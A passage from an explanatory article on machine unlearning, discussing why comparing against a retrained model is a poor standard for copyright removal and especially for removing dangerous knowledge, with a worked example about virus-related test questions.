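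A likelihood ratio could help with the second problem. If the parties trained many models with the picture and many without it, they could estimate how much the picture raises the chance of a similar output. Training that many models would be extremely expensive at the scale of current image generators, and it would not solve the problem of copies that nobody had found.

### Dangerous knowledge

A retrained model is least suitable as a standard when the aim is to remove a dangerous ability. In that case, the forget set is only a sample of the material that could teach a model that ability, and much of the rest has legitimate uses. Bogen and colleagues note that removal works on identifiable pieces of data, but knowing how to make a toxic molecule may depend on patterns spread across many texts.

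Suppose a developer removes 100 papers about a dangerous virus, and a model retrained without them still correctly answers 60% of a set of four-option questions about the virus because the retain set includes textbooks that cover it. An unlearned model that also scores 60% may pass every comparison with the retrained model, but it has kept most of the dangerous knowledge. A model that scores 25%, the rate for guessing, is easy to distinguish from the retrained model, yet it is the one the developer wanted. The developer should therefore test what the model knows about the virus, including with indirect questions.

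Tests of knowledge-level unlearning can never be exhaustive, because there is always another way to ask. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to evaluate this kind of unlearning faithfully, in which case unlearning may be the wrong tool for safety or copyright. Even a reliable test would cover only what the model produces. People can also use innocuous answers for harmful purposes, and no change to the training data prevents that.
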